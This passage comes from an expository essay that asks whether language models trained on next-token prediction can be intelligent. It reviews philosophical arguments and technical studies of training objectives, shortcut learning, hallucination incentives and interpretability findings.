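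Suppose one in a million training tokens is a two-digit prime from a list of products and their factors. There are 21 two-digit primes, so a model that gives each of them the same probability has a loss of ln 21, or about 3.04, on each of these tokens. A model that always gives the correct factor a probability of 1 has a loss of zero. Learning to factorise would therefore lower the average loss by only about 0.000003. The same weights could probably lower it more by helping to predict common words. For long primes, a model can also improve without factorising, by learning that they always end in 1, 3, 7 or 9.

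Yudkowsky also calls it "naked mathematical truth" that predicting text is harder than being a human. Commenters objected that he was comparing perfect performance on one task with ordinary performance on another. People could also keep improving indefinitely at some tasks, such as chess. According to one reviewer, he retreated in the discussion to the claim that being human isn't enough to solve the prediction task, which is more modest and true.

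The modest claim still undermines the third premise. If a system can predict some tokens well only by working something out, then the fact that it predicts tokens is no reason to think it never works anything out. Whether a particular model does so depends on what it learned.

But "necessarily" goes too far. An imaginary table that stored the right probabilities for every possible text would predict perfectly, and Block would say it understood nothing. Nobody could build that table, for the same reasons nobody could build his conversational one. So very good prediction across a wide range of unfamiliar text is strong evidence of some understanding but doesn't guarantee it.

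The third premise also depends on what counts as thinking. Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang have argued on grounds of rationality that language models don't think. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, reply that this argument fails and also leaves open the possibility of purely associative thinking, as when the word "salt" might make someone think of pepper without any reasoning. They believe that if language models think at all, they probably think only in this way.

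If they are right, a critic who shows that models merely associate one thing with another has not thereby shown that models don't think. Block's sense of intelligence covers "thought or reason", so a purely associative mind might just qualify. But people who say that a model reasoned its way to a proof are usually claiming more than association.

### Whether the known mechanism explains everything

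Someone can give up the second premise and still think that how models came to exist undermines the case for their intelligence. Chen and colleagues want people to judge humans and language models by the same kind of evidence, their behaviour. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects that nobody fully understands how human minds produce behaviour, whereas engineers designed language models and know their operating principles, namely the statistical optimisation of token prediction. He thinks these principles already explain a model's behaviour without bringing in intelligence. On his view, establishing that a system has general intelligence would require finding behaviour that its known mechanism can't fully explain.

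Engineers can know the training rule without knowing what mechanism training produced. Most language models are *transformers*, a type of neural network. *AI and humanity's long conversation* recommends thinking of a transformer as a family of possible predictors, one for each setting of its parameters. The training rule describes how a computer searches this family for a good predictor, but not whether the search ended with one that stores the answers to sums or one that works them out by carrying digits. Since the rule could be the same in both cases, it can't explain why one network answers an unfamiliar sum and another doesn't. Vannacci concedes that a model's complexity makes it difficult to retrace the steps behind an output, but an explanation of the output has to include those steps.

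Suppose researchers retraced every step of a model's computation and could explain everything it did in terms of numbers and operations. By Vannacci's standard, nobody could then ever establish that the model was intelligent. But if neuroscientists could one day explain everything a woman said in terms of her brain cells, they would have learned how she thinks, and it wouldn't follow that she had never had a thought. Only poorly understood systems can meet Vannacci's standard, so it measures people's ignorance of a system rather than its intelligence.

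Vannacci could reasonably reply that people don't have to meet the standard, because the concept of intelligence comes from them. But then the difference between people and models would depend on whether models resemble people in the ways that matter for intelligence, rather than on how well anyone understands either. We can't tell from the training rule whether models resemble people in those ways.

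He is right that some explanations leave no room for intelligence. Once people learn that ELIZA finds the word "father" and prints a stock reply, they have no reason to think it understands anything about fathers. But that is because the mechanism is a keyword search, with nothing resembling thought. Explaining how a calculator carries digits, by contrast, confirms that it really adds. So whether an explanation of a model's behaviour counts against its intelligence depends on what mechanism researchers find.

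### What a system's origins are evidence of

In his comments on Daily Nous, Maudlin makes a more modest objection that is harder to answer. He thinks that anyone inferring intelligence from behaviour has to take into account everything people know. In a grocery store, a quick look is usually enough to tell whether something was grown or manufactured. But a shopper who knew that many people had spent a lot of time making imitation fruit, and that some of it might be on the shelves, shouldn't rely on a quick look.

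Maudlin thinks that people are in this position with language models, because they know that large teams of engineers built them and that the models never grew up or went to school. He would find the inference much more plausible for a silicon-based alien, because it would presumably have evolved in a somewhat similar way to people.

A calculation supports his reasoning. Suppose the imitations look exactly like real apples. Something that looks like an apple then has a 99.9% chance of being real if one item in a thousand is an imitation, but only a 50% chance if half of them are. How strongly an item's appearance counts as evidence therefore depends on what the shopper knows about its origin.

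In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that developers design language models to produce the signs of thought, so it is circular to judge the models by those signs. This is a problem when a system can produce a sign without the thing it is supposed to indicate. Engineers design bridges to carry heavy loads, and testing them with heavy loads is still informative. But if human raters reward answers that sound thoughtful, a model can learn to sound thoughtful without getting any better at solving problems.

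Some behaviour is therefore much better evidence of intelligence than other behaviour. A model that has learned from human text will tend to write like a person whether or not it thinks, so a friendly style or a report of its feelings is weak evidence. A correct proof of a new theorem is stronger evidence, because sounding like a mathematician doesn't make a proof correct. Maudlin's point weakens the argument that models are intelligent because they pass Turing tests more than the argument that they are intelligent because they produce original mathematics.

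Maudlin says that outputs alone could never persuade him that a system was intelligent, and he cites the lookup table as proof that they aren't enough. The table is a fair objection to defining intelligence by outputs, but it is too large to explain a real model's behaviour. Maudlin responds that language models prove that an unintelligent system can be much smaller than the table and still produce mostly good outputs. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

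The shopper can also cut the item open. Suppose half the items are imitations, every real apple has flesh and seeds inside, and only one imitation in a hundred does. An item with flesh and seeds then has about a 99% chance of being real (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.005)). The shopper was right to suspect the shop, but the direct evidence outweighs that suspicion.

The same can happen with language models, because Maudlin treats origins as evidence and doesn't define intelligence by them. He thinks being intelligent means doing something appropriately similar to what people do, and a system's history is one clue to whether it does. A model's origins would be a much weaker reason for doubt if researchers found that it solved unfamiliar problems by steps that fitted the structure of those problems. Finding a large collection of shortcuts that happened to work on common questions would confirm his suspicion.

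## How the training objective shapes what is learned

A training objective is a poor guide to whether a system is intelligent, but it does influence what the system learns. Probability theory implies that producing one token at a time does not make any ability impossible, at least with unlimited computing power. Predicting which of the possible functions training will find is much harder.

### Whole texts from single tokens

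Suppose that after "She ate", a writer continues with "an apple" half the time, "a pear" 30% of the time and "an orange" 20% of the time. A predictor can match this writer one token at a time. It gives "an" probability 0.7 and "a" probability 0.3. After "an", it gives "apple" probability 5/7 and "orange" 2/7. It then produces "an apple" with probability 0.7 × 5/7 = 0.5, as the writer does.

The *chain rule of probability* extends this to texts of any length:

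p(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_(T−1))

By the chain rule, the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it. This holds for any distribution over texts, including texts by someone who plans each paragraph before writing it.

The example also shows that predicting one token can involve considering the tokens after it. "An" is right only if the next word starts with a vowel sound, so its probability depends on which fruit is coming. To arrive at 0.7, a predictor has to account for everything that could follow.

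*Thinking into the Future* (2026) notes that going left to right is only one way to split up the probability of a text. A predictor could choose the fruit first, which would make the article ("a" or "an") certain. Both orders can describe the same distribution of text, but one can make the individual predictions much easier.

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, make the link between single tokens and whole texts more precise. An *energy-based model* gives one score to each complete response and makes high-scoring responses more probable:

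p(response) = e^score / (the sum of e^score over all possible responses)

Scores of ln 5, ln 3 and ln 2 for "an apple", "a pear" and "an orange" would give the writer's probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Blondel and colleagues prove that models that score whole responses correspond one to one with next-token models, and show how to convert between them. The conversion from whole-response scores to token scores works backwards from the end of the response. The score for "an" combines the scores of everything that can follow it, ln(5 + 2) = ln 7, while the score for "a" is ln 3. "An" therefore gets a probability of 7/10, as before.

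In post-training, developers often reward a model for whole answers while penalising it for moving too far from the original model. Ideally, this training would multiply each answer's original probability by e^reward, then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. If a model gives a correct answer a probability of 0.1 and a wrong one 0.9, and the correct answer earns a reward of 3 and the wrong one 0, the correct answer's probability rises to about 0.69. This ideal is an energy-based model, and Blondel and colleagues describe post-training as approximating it with a next-token model. So we can't tell whether developers trained a system on single tokens or on whole answers just from the fact that it outputs next-token probabilities.

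The equivalence doesn't account for how much computation is needed. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 responses of twenty tokens, far too many to add up scores for all of them. The list of products and their prime factors raises the same problem. The chain rule guarantees that the right predictor exists as a mathematical function, but not that a network of reasonable size can compute it or that training will find it.

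### What a low loss guarantees

Cao and Vempala (2025) prove in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* that, under certain assumptions, training a model to predict one token at a time teaches it more than local patterns. This counters a common suspicion that such a model would write sentences that sound right but paragraphs that are incoherent.

They imagine a checker that reads a passage from the training distribution up to some point, and then the next *k* tokens, which come from either the original text or the model. The checker prints 1 if it finds a fault, such as an invalid step in a calculation, and 0 otherwise. Its *advantage* is the difference between how often it prints 1 for the model's continuations and for the real ones, averaged over all starting points. If it flags 7% of the model's continuations and 2% of the real ones, its advantage is 0.05.

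In the theorem, both the model and the checker are *recurrent networks*, which read a text token by token and carry a working memory forward. For any window length *k*, any maximum size and running time for the checker, and any tolerance ε, minimising the ordinary next-token loss yields, with at least 90% probability, a model against which no such checker has an advantage greater than ε. The required model size grows polynomially with *k*, the checker's size and 1/ε, and doesn't depend on document length.

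The proof turns any successful checker into a way of improving the model:

1. Suppose a checker has an advantage of α. Make every continuation that it flags slightly less probable, by multiplying its probability by e^(−α) and rescaling.
2. This lowers the next-token loss by at least α²/4k. For an advantage of 0.05 and a window of 10 tokens, that is 0.0000625.
3. A slightly larger network can carry out the adjustment. So if the best slightly larger network doesn't lower the loss by that much, no such checker exists.
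4. The loss can't keep falling. With 50,000 tokens, a model that guesses uniformly has a loss of about 10.8, which leaves room for at most about 173,000 drops of this size. Cao and Vempala pick the starting size at random from a range ten times as long, which is where the 90% comes from.

If a small network could verify the steps of a derivation, then a model that minimises the loss will produce valid derivations within the window almost as often as the training text does. This holds even if nobody builds that network or knows what it checks. But because the model is always compared with the training text, it can pass every check and still repeat that text's mistakes.

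The theorem strongly supports the claim that predicting single tokens can, in principle, teach longer structure. It is much weaker evidence about actual language models. Most are transformers, and their developers reduce the loss as far as they can on a finite amount of text, with no guarantee of reaching the minimum. The model in the proof may also need running time that grows exponentially with the window, which Cao and Vempala think is unavoidable for some texts, such as lists of factorised numbers. Because the advantage is an average, a model could also fail completely on a type of passage that makes up 1% of the text and still meet a tolerance of 0.05.

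### Whether small errors add up

Critics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun have argued that generating text one token at a time is bound to go wrong over long stretches. If each token has a 1% chance of being a mistake, the chance of generating 200 tokens without a mistake is 0.99^200, or about 13%.

This calculation assumes that one wrong token ruins the answer. But a model can correct its mistakes, as a person can cross out a wrong step in a proof, and other software can check its work. The calculation also treats the 1% as fixed, though more training may reduce it.

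Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that the results of next-token training depend on whether the family of models it searches includes one that matches the source of the text. If it does, then with enough data the quality of what the trained model generates needn't fall as texts get longer. If it doesn't, training can settle on a model whose errors grow with length, even though the family contains a much better one. Changing the loss can help, but they prove that any objective that adds up a separate loss for each token has this weakness in the worst case. Other methods avoid it in theory but take far too much computing.

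The critics have a point because no real network matches the source of all internet text, but a worst case may be nothing like ordinary text. There is also reason to expect some trouble because a model always continues from the correct earlier tokens during training (*teacher forcing*), but from its own tokens, including its mistakes, when it generates text. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) write in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* that models trained this way never learn to handle errors that build up. Their remedy is to have the model generate continuations during training and compare the statistics of these with those of real ones. In their experiments, this was as accurate as reinforcement learning, without anyone having to score the answers.

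### A path that training fails to find

All this concerns models that have already learned to predict well. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) found a simple task on which teacher forcing prevents a model from learning to predict well.

The task is to find a route through a network of numbered points. Several arms lead away from a starting point, and the goal is at the end of one of them. With two arms, the network might be:

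- 7 → 4 → 8 → 2
- 7 → 3 → 9 → 5

The model receives the arrows in a random order (8→2, 7→3, 9→5, 4→8, 7→4, 3→9), then the start, 7, and the goal, 2. The correct answer is 7, 4, 8, 2. A person would probably work backwards from the goal. Only 8 leads to 2, only 4 leads to 8, and only 7 leads to 4.

In training, the answer yields three exercises after the starting point:

| The model has | It must predict | What is enough to get it right |
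|---|---|---|
| The arrows, start and goal, then 7 | 4 | Tracing the whole route back from the goal |
| The same, then 7, 4 | 8 | Finding the arrow that starts at 4 |
| The same, then 7, 4, 8 | 2 | Finding the arrow that starts at 8 |

For the later points, the model can follow the next arrow and ignore the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut a *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to its trainer's involuntary movements.

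The shortcut also makes the first step harder to learn. Once a model can follow arrows, it no longer learns anything about working backwards from predicting the later points. It can learn this only from whether it got the first point right, which depends on every step of the backward search. A model that gets most of that search right scores no better than one that guesses, so training does not reward small improvements.

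Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on 200,000 examples and tested them on new networks of points with the same shape but different numbers. They also tried *teacherless* training, in which they replaced the correct earlier points with a meaningless symbol, so the model had to predict the whole route from the arrows, start and goal. In *reversed* training, they kept teacher forcing but wrote the answer from the goal back to the start. These are the results for GPT-2 Large, an older language model already trained on ordinary text.

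| Arms | Points on each route, with the start | Chance | Standard | Teacherless | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

With standard training, the models did no better than picking an arm at random. To confirm that they had learned the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a random first step and let them continue. Except on the twenty-arm task, the models followed the arm that step was on to its end at least 95.9% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. Mamba, which isn't a transformer, failed in the same way, so the problem isn't limited to transformers.

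The experiment is good evidence that training targets affect what a model learns, because the targets changed while the arrows, the network and the number of examples stayed the same. But it doesn't show that next-token prediction can't teach planning, since reversed training also uses next-token prediction, with the same loss and teacher forcing, and it worked almost perfectly. Training failed when this objective was combined with answers written in an unhelpful order.

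Cao and Vempala's theorem is about models that minimise the loss, so this failure is not a counterexample. A model that guesses between two arms has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, on the first step of each new route, while a model that traced the route back would have a loss of zero. Standard training didn't find this better predictor, although reversed training suggests that the network could learn the necessary steps.

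Bachmann and Nagarajan didn't test very large models, and they say it is unclear whether ordinary text causes the same problem. They suspect that stories do, because an author has to decide on the ending before planting the clues. A model that had learned to write out the backward search before answering could avoid the problem. Later researchers have tried to train models to plan ahead, as in the "latent lookahead" method of *Thinking into the Future*, and researchers who look inside language models have found some that plan ahead after learning from ordinary text. The path-finding result therefore identifies a real weakness of next-token training, but it doesn't always affect current models.

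### Reinforcement learning after prediction

Writing out intermediate steps is also central to *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025). The paper investigates why reinforcement learning improves a model so quickly after long training on prediction has stalled.

Their main task is *parity*, which means deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. The string 1 0 1 1 0 does, because it has three. Parity is very hard to learn in one step, because changing any bit reverses the answer and knowing all the bits but one gives no information about it. It is easy to learn with a running tally. After each bit of this string, the tally is odd, odd, even, odd, odd, and each entry depends only on the previous entry and one new bit.

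Tsilivis and colleagues trained a small transformer with next-token prediction on a mix of long demonstrations, which gave the tally after every bit of a string, and short ones, which gave only the final answer. When the strings had 50 bits and 25% of the demonstrations were long, accuracy was still about 50%, no better than guessing, after more than ten million examples. The researchers then switched to reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers. Accuracy soon rose to 100%, and the typical response grew from one step to 50.

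The transformer had already learned the tally method during the first stage. When the program sampled tokens according to their probabilities, about 25% of the transformer's responses were long and correct. The other 75% were short guesses, half of them right, so its overall accuracy was 25% + 37.5% = 62.5%. The program usually took the most probable token at each step, which hid this ability.

A short calculation explains why. Let *p* be the share of long demonstrations. The first entry of a long response just copies the first bit. A short response matches the first bit half the time, by coincidence. So among all responses that begin by matching the first bit, the share that continue is:

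p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p)

When *p* is 25%, the probability of continuing is 40%, so the program always stops because stopping is more probable. Continuing becomes more probable when *p* is above one third. In the experiments, accuracy after training on prediction alone jumped from chance to near perfect at about that value of *p*.

Reinforcement learning raises the share of long responses. All the long responses are correct but only half of the short ones are, so rewarding correct answers doubles the odds of a long response in each round. The share rises from 25% to 40% after one round, which is above the threshold. Even if only 1% of the demonstrations were long, six rounds would be enough to cross it. Tsilivis and colleagues prove a version of this result for a simplified model.

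Tsilivis and colleagues found a similar pattern when small models learned to multiply, and when a Llama model with 3 billion parameters learned school mathematics from examples, only 5% of which included the reasoning. Reinforcement learning quickly raised the Llama model's accuracy to the level it could reach with reasoning in every example, and then higher. By the end, its answers no longer resembled the examples, and the researchers think it was drawing on its original training. But in the hardest multiplication task, which used seven-digit numbers and in which 10% of the demonstrations were long, the model never learned the long method from prediction, so reinforcement learning could not strengthen it.

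In the parity task, the model learned the method through prediction and came to use it through reward. This fits Block's distinction between a capacity and a disposition. Someone who tested the model before reinforcement learning would have concluded that it couldn't do the task, although it already had the ability. The result also counts against the idea that everything impressive about current assistants must come from post-training. How far it extends to large models is uncertain, because the demonstrations here contained a complete and correct method, and for a new research problem there may be no such method to learn from.

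### Errors that follow the probability of the answer

The experiments described so far used small networks and artificial tasks. In 2023, McCoy and his colleagues tried to predict the errors of large commercial models from their training objective. They reasoned that a system trained to produce probable text would do better when the correct answer was itself probable text, even in tasks where probability shouldn't matter. They found this in several models. For example, the models were better at reversing a list of words when the reversed list was a likely sequence.

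The effect persisted in a model trained to reason. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "dog" becomes "qbt". The rule is the same whether the message is an ordinary sentence or an odd string of words, yet o1-preview decoded 92% of the most probable messages and only 47% of the least probable.

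It also had more trouble with rare tasks than with common ones, though less than earlier models did. A shift of 13 is common on the internet, while a shift of 12 is rare. The model did equally well on both when the messages were highly probable, but better on the common shift when they weren't. Sometimes the difference appeared only in the number of tokens it used, which was far higher when it formed acronyms from the second letters of words (99.9% accuracy) than from the first letters (100%).

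A bias toward probable text could produce these errors. When one letter of a decoded message is uncertain, the model will tend to output the letter that makes an ordinary word, which improves accuracy on ordinary messages but reduces it on strange ones.

These results are weaker evidence about causes than the path-finding experiment, because nobody trained a second o1-preview without next-token prediction for comparison. But McCoy and colleagues predicted the pattern from the objective before they looked for it, and it persisted after a large change in how developers train models. However, o1-preview dates from September 2024, so its scores are weak evidence of how accurate current models are. Its results on acronyms suggest that a better model could stop making the errors and still have more difficulty with improbable answers.

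People also decode familiar sentences more easily than strings of unrelated words, so this sensitivity alone isn't a sign that a system can't think. But someone who had mastered the cipher and checked each letter would decode nearly all the improbable messages correctly. Its low score on them means o1-preview wasn't applying the rule reliably.

### Why models guess confidently

Language models sometimes invent a date or a reference and state it as if it were certain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and his co-authors argue that both the training objective and the way people grade models contribute to this.

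Part of the problem arises in next-token training. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out as it can a sum it has never seen. The next-token loss doesn't reward false confidence, because a model that knows nothing about the date would do best to spread its probability evenly over the year. But biographies say "born on 4 May" far more often than "born on a date I don't know". A model that has learned how biographies are written will therefore begin a sentence that needs a date, and the program that picks tokens from the model's probabilities then has to pick one.

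Post-training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to prefer a model that always guesses. Students guess for the same reason in multiple-choice exams that don't penalize wrong answers.

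Kalai and his co-authors propose changing how answers are scored. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and declining to answer scores zero. At 60% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should decline. At 80% confidence, it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should answer. The break-even point is 75% confidence.

Reinforcement learning that only rewards correct answers encourages guessing, as does an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. Jelassi and colleagues report that this training harms a model's *calibration*, the match between its probabilities and how often it is right. The explanation is plausible, and it implies that some invented facts result from choices that developers and testers could change. It doesn't cover every mistake, since a model can also confidently repeat errors from its training text.

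### Why this doesn't settle whether a system is intelligent

The training objective affects what a model learns. It helped cause the path-finding model's tendency to follow arrows and probably o1-preview's trouble with improbable messages, and it also led the parity model to learn its tally. But drawing a conclusion about intelligence from these effects is difficult for several reasons.

The same objective can produce very different methods, as it did with addition. Two copies of GPT-2 Large learned from the same kind of routes with the same loss, but one found its way to the goal while the other guessed.

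An intelligent system can also make errors that come from its training. Most people can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards because they learned it forwards. The difference reflects how they store the alphabet and isn't evidence that they can't think. An error is more serious if it shows that a system lacks a general ability it seemed to have, as when the path-finding model confidently outputs a path to the wrong end.

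The successes don't settle the question either. The parity model learned a correct general method, but tracking whether a count is odd or even is hardly thought or reason in Block's sense. To count as intelligent, a system would need many such methods and the ability to choose and combine them for new problems.

Errors can still help identify the method behind a correct answer. Given the right first step of a route, a model that follows arrows and a model that has traced the route back from the goal give the same answers on the later steps. Supplying a wrong first step shows which model is following arrows. Researchers can design such a test for a small artificial task because they know what the shortcut is likely to be. They usually don't know this for a large model that has learned from most of the internet, so they have to examine its computation.

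## What researchers find inside models trained by prediction

If Block is right, whether a language model is intelligent depends on how it gets from a question to an answer. No language model is big enough to hold his lookup table, but one might still be a cut-down version of it, with stored answers to common questions and crude rules for everything else.

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) take this suspicion as their null hypothesis, which stands unless evidence refutes it. Similarly, psychologists who study animals try to explain clever behaviour by reflexes or conditioning before they credit an animal with anything more.

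The suspicion has some basis, because neural networks can memorise millions of randomly assigned labels, where there is no pattern to learn. Test questions and their answers can also leak into a model's training text. Millière and Buckner nevertheless argue that language models are more than stores of replies, because they can blend patterns from their training text into new outputs. They explain psychologism as the view that a model is intelligent only if it represents some of what people know about the world and gets its answers by suitable operations on those representations.

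A network can memorise answers at first and later switch to a general method. In the second part of their work, Millière and Buckner describe how Neel Nanda and his colleagues observed this in small transformers trained to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. At first the networks memorised the sums in their training data and failed on others, while a general method gradually formed in their weights. This method turned each number into a rotation and combined the two rotations to get the answer. Accuracy on new sums rose sharply only after weight decay, which keeps pushing weights towards zero during training, had removed the memorised answers.

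So a transformer can learn a rule even if it begins by storing answers. Those networks were tiny, though, and were trained on only one kind of problem.

### Reading a model's activity and changing it

As a network processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. Researchers have two main ways to find out what these numbers do.

One method is to train a *probe*, a small separate program that predicts a fact from the network's activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner imagine someone throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond wouldn't represent the word.

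The other way is to change the activations and see what happens to the output. Suppose a researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and saves its activations. She then runs it on "The capital of Germany is", but replaces one part of the activations with the same part from the first run. If the model now answers "Paris", that part carried information about the country, and the model was using it.

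### A board recovered from lists of moves

In the board game Othello, a player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on where all the discs are. In 2022, Kenneth Li and his co-authors trained a small GPT-style network to predict the next move from a list of earlier ones, with each move given as a token naming a square. The network received no rules and no picture of the board.

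After training, the network nearly always proposed legal moves, and probes could recover the position of the discs from its activations. When the researchers altered the activations to fit a different board, the network's proposed moves changed to match. Nanda and his colleagues later found that the network recorded each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Using this form, they could read the board with a very simple probe and change a square with simple arithmetic on the activations.

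This is strong evidence that the network worked out the position and used it to choose moves. If the network were only a table of stored replies, making it treat an empty square as occupied would require rewriting the reply to every list of moves that left the square empty.

Millière and Buckner are cautious about extending the result to language models. Othello has a small board and exact rules, while a model of the real world would be much harder to learn. Networks also tend to rely on shortcuts as long as these keep lowering the loss.

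### Accurate orbits without the law of force

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks like this use the board when they learn something new. They gave a trained network a hundred examples of a task whose right answer depended only on the board, then looked at how it answered other cases. A network that relied on the board should give the same answer whenever two lists of moves led to the same position.

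The researchers tried five network designs, each trained on 20 million Othello games. The networks' top choice was a legal move about 90% of the time, but they did badly on the new tasks. On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), the trained transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, while a transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71. For telling different boards apart, the trained transformer scored 0.62 and the untrained one 0.84.

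The trained networks tended to treat boards that allowed the same next moves as if they were the same board. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the same legal moves as the correct one.

These findings are compatible with the earlier ones. Li and his co-authors changed the network's activations while it was predicting moves, and found that it used its representation of the board to make those predictions. Vafa and colleagues found that the board representation had little influence on what the network learned next.

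Another of their experiments concerns planets. Johannes Kepler could predict a planet's position from the shape of its orbit, an ellipse. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipse by a force between the planet and the sun, proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

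They then trained it further on examples of the true force and found that it did poorly on other cases, even for our own solar system. With a larger set of examples, they used a program to search for the formula that best fit the network's predicted forces. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they ran the same search on the predictions of a simple model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

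The task was harder than it looks. A planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same path whatever its mass, so the network could hardly have inferred the mass from the planet's positions. Vafa and colleagues therefore also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and supplied two true values from each pair. This time the search returned m₁/e^r, which at least shrinks with distance, but at the wrong rate. If r doubles from 10 to 20, the true force falls to a quarter, while m₁/e^r falls to about one part in 22,000.

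The five formulas probably came from the search for a formula, not from five laws the network had learned. If the network predicts forces poorly, the search will fit different chance patterns in each sample. It is safer to conclude that the network found a way to predict orbits that didn't help it predict forces. Kepler's ellipses had the same limitation, and Kepler was certainly intelligent. But the result does refute the idea that a system must have grasped the underlying law if it predicts accurately.

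Vafa and colleagues didn't establish why the network failed. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) follows up their experiment and looks for the cause in the network's *inductive biases*, its tendency to learn some patterns rather than others. In 2023, Lemos and colleagues used another kind of network to recover Newton's law of gravity from orbits, but they had built his laws of motion into its design.

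### Information the next token doesn't need

In the Othello experiments, probes recover some discs better than chance even though those discs have no effect on which moves are currently legal. The network could ignore them and still predict the next move perfectly. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain this result by tracing where the training signal comes from.

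Rofin and colleagues distinguish three effects of training a transformer to predict the next token. *Direct learning* is the effect of the training signal from the very next token. The signal also comes from later tokens, and because a transformer can use its activations from earlier positions, training favours activations that will be useful later. This effect is known as *pre-caching*. The third effect, *circuit sharing*, occurs because the same weights process every position, so a computation that helps at one position also runs at others where it is no use.

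Researchers measured how much direct learning, pre-caching and circuit sharing each contributed as an Othello network learned. For squares that didn't affect the next move, pre-caching and circuit sharing both contributed, but direct learning had no measurable effect. For squares that did affect the next move, direct learning clearly helped. The network therefore learned the whole board but represented the immediately relevant squares more reliably, which fits what Vafa and colleagues found.

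Rofin and colleagues also trained tiny language models on children's stories. In one version they blocked pre-caching, so training did not push any position to prepare information for later ones. The loss rose from 2.53 to 3.29, so the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 8% to below 4%. The model kept nearly all its information about grammar, such as whether a word was a noun.

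These results show that training a model to predict the next token can also favour computation that only becomes useful later in the text. This counts against the suggestion, sometimes made by critics, that such training favours only what helps predict the next word.

### Sums and shortcuts

In 2025, Anthropic traced a method that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add numbers, which combines a rough estimate of the sum with an exact last digit. For 37+48, one path would estimate about 85 and the other would supply the final 5. The answer is right whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. An estimate of 91, which is off by 6, would lead to 95, the nearest number ending in 5.

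This method differs from both the stored table and the carrying program. The table needs 10,000 entries, but there are only 100 pairs of last digits, and the result for each pair applies to 100 sums. Unlike carrying, though, the method doesn't extend to longer numbers. For two five-digit numbers, the estimate would still have to be within 5 of a total that could be almost 200,000.

Some researchers would call these two paths shortcuts. Vafa and colleagues cite two studies from 2024, one of an Othello network and one of arithmetic in language models, that found "bags of heuristics" instead of a coherent model of the game or a single algorithm. A bag of heuristics is a set of many narrow rules that each push the output towards certain answers. For 37+48, one rule might favour totals in the eighties because the numbers are near 40 and 50, while another might favour totals ending in 5. The model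 outputs 85 because more rules favour it than any other number.

A bag of heuristics differs from a store of replies because its rules can combine to answer a sum that was never in the training data. But the rules may not cover every case, so a model that relies on them may do well on familiar problems and fail on slightly unusual ones. The Othello networks that confused boards with the same legal moves may be an example.

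It isn't always clear whether to describe what a model does as a set of heuristics or a correct method. Claude's two paths for addition look like a pair of heuristics, but if together they get every two-digit sum right, they are also a correct method for two-digit sums. Researchers who find shortcuts in a model still have to find out what range of problems those shortcuts solve before concluding anything about its intelligence.

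### Keeping count of a line

Another Anthropic study examined how Claude predicts line breaks in text with lines of a fixed width. To predict when a line will end, the model has to keep track of how many characters the line already has, because the tokens don't include this number.

In Astral Codex Ten's simplified account, Claude represents each possible count of characters in a line as a point on a helical curve in six dimensions. It compares the count with the expected length by, in effect, rotating one curve against another. This takes fewer features than having a separate one for each count, which would require 100 features for a line of 100 characters. It also separates nearby counts better than a single quantity that grows with the count, because a network can't distinguish close values of one quantity finely enough.

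The model is indeed only predicting a line-break token. Millière and Buckner use the term "Re-description Fallacy" for treating such a statement as an answer to questions about how a model works.

### Words a model has ready

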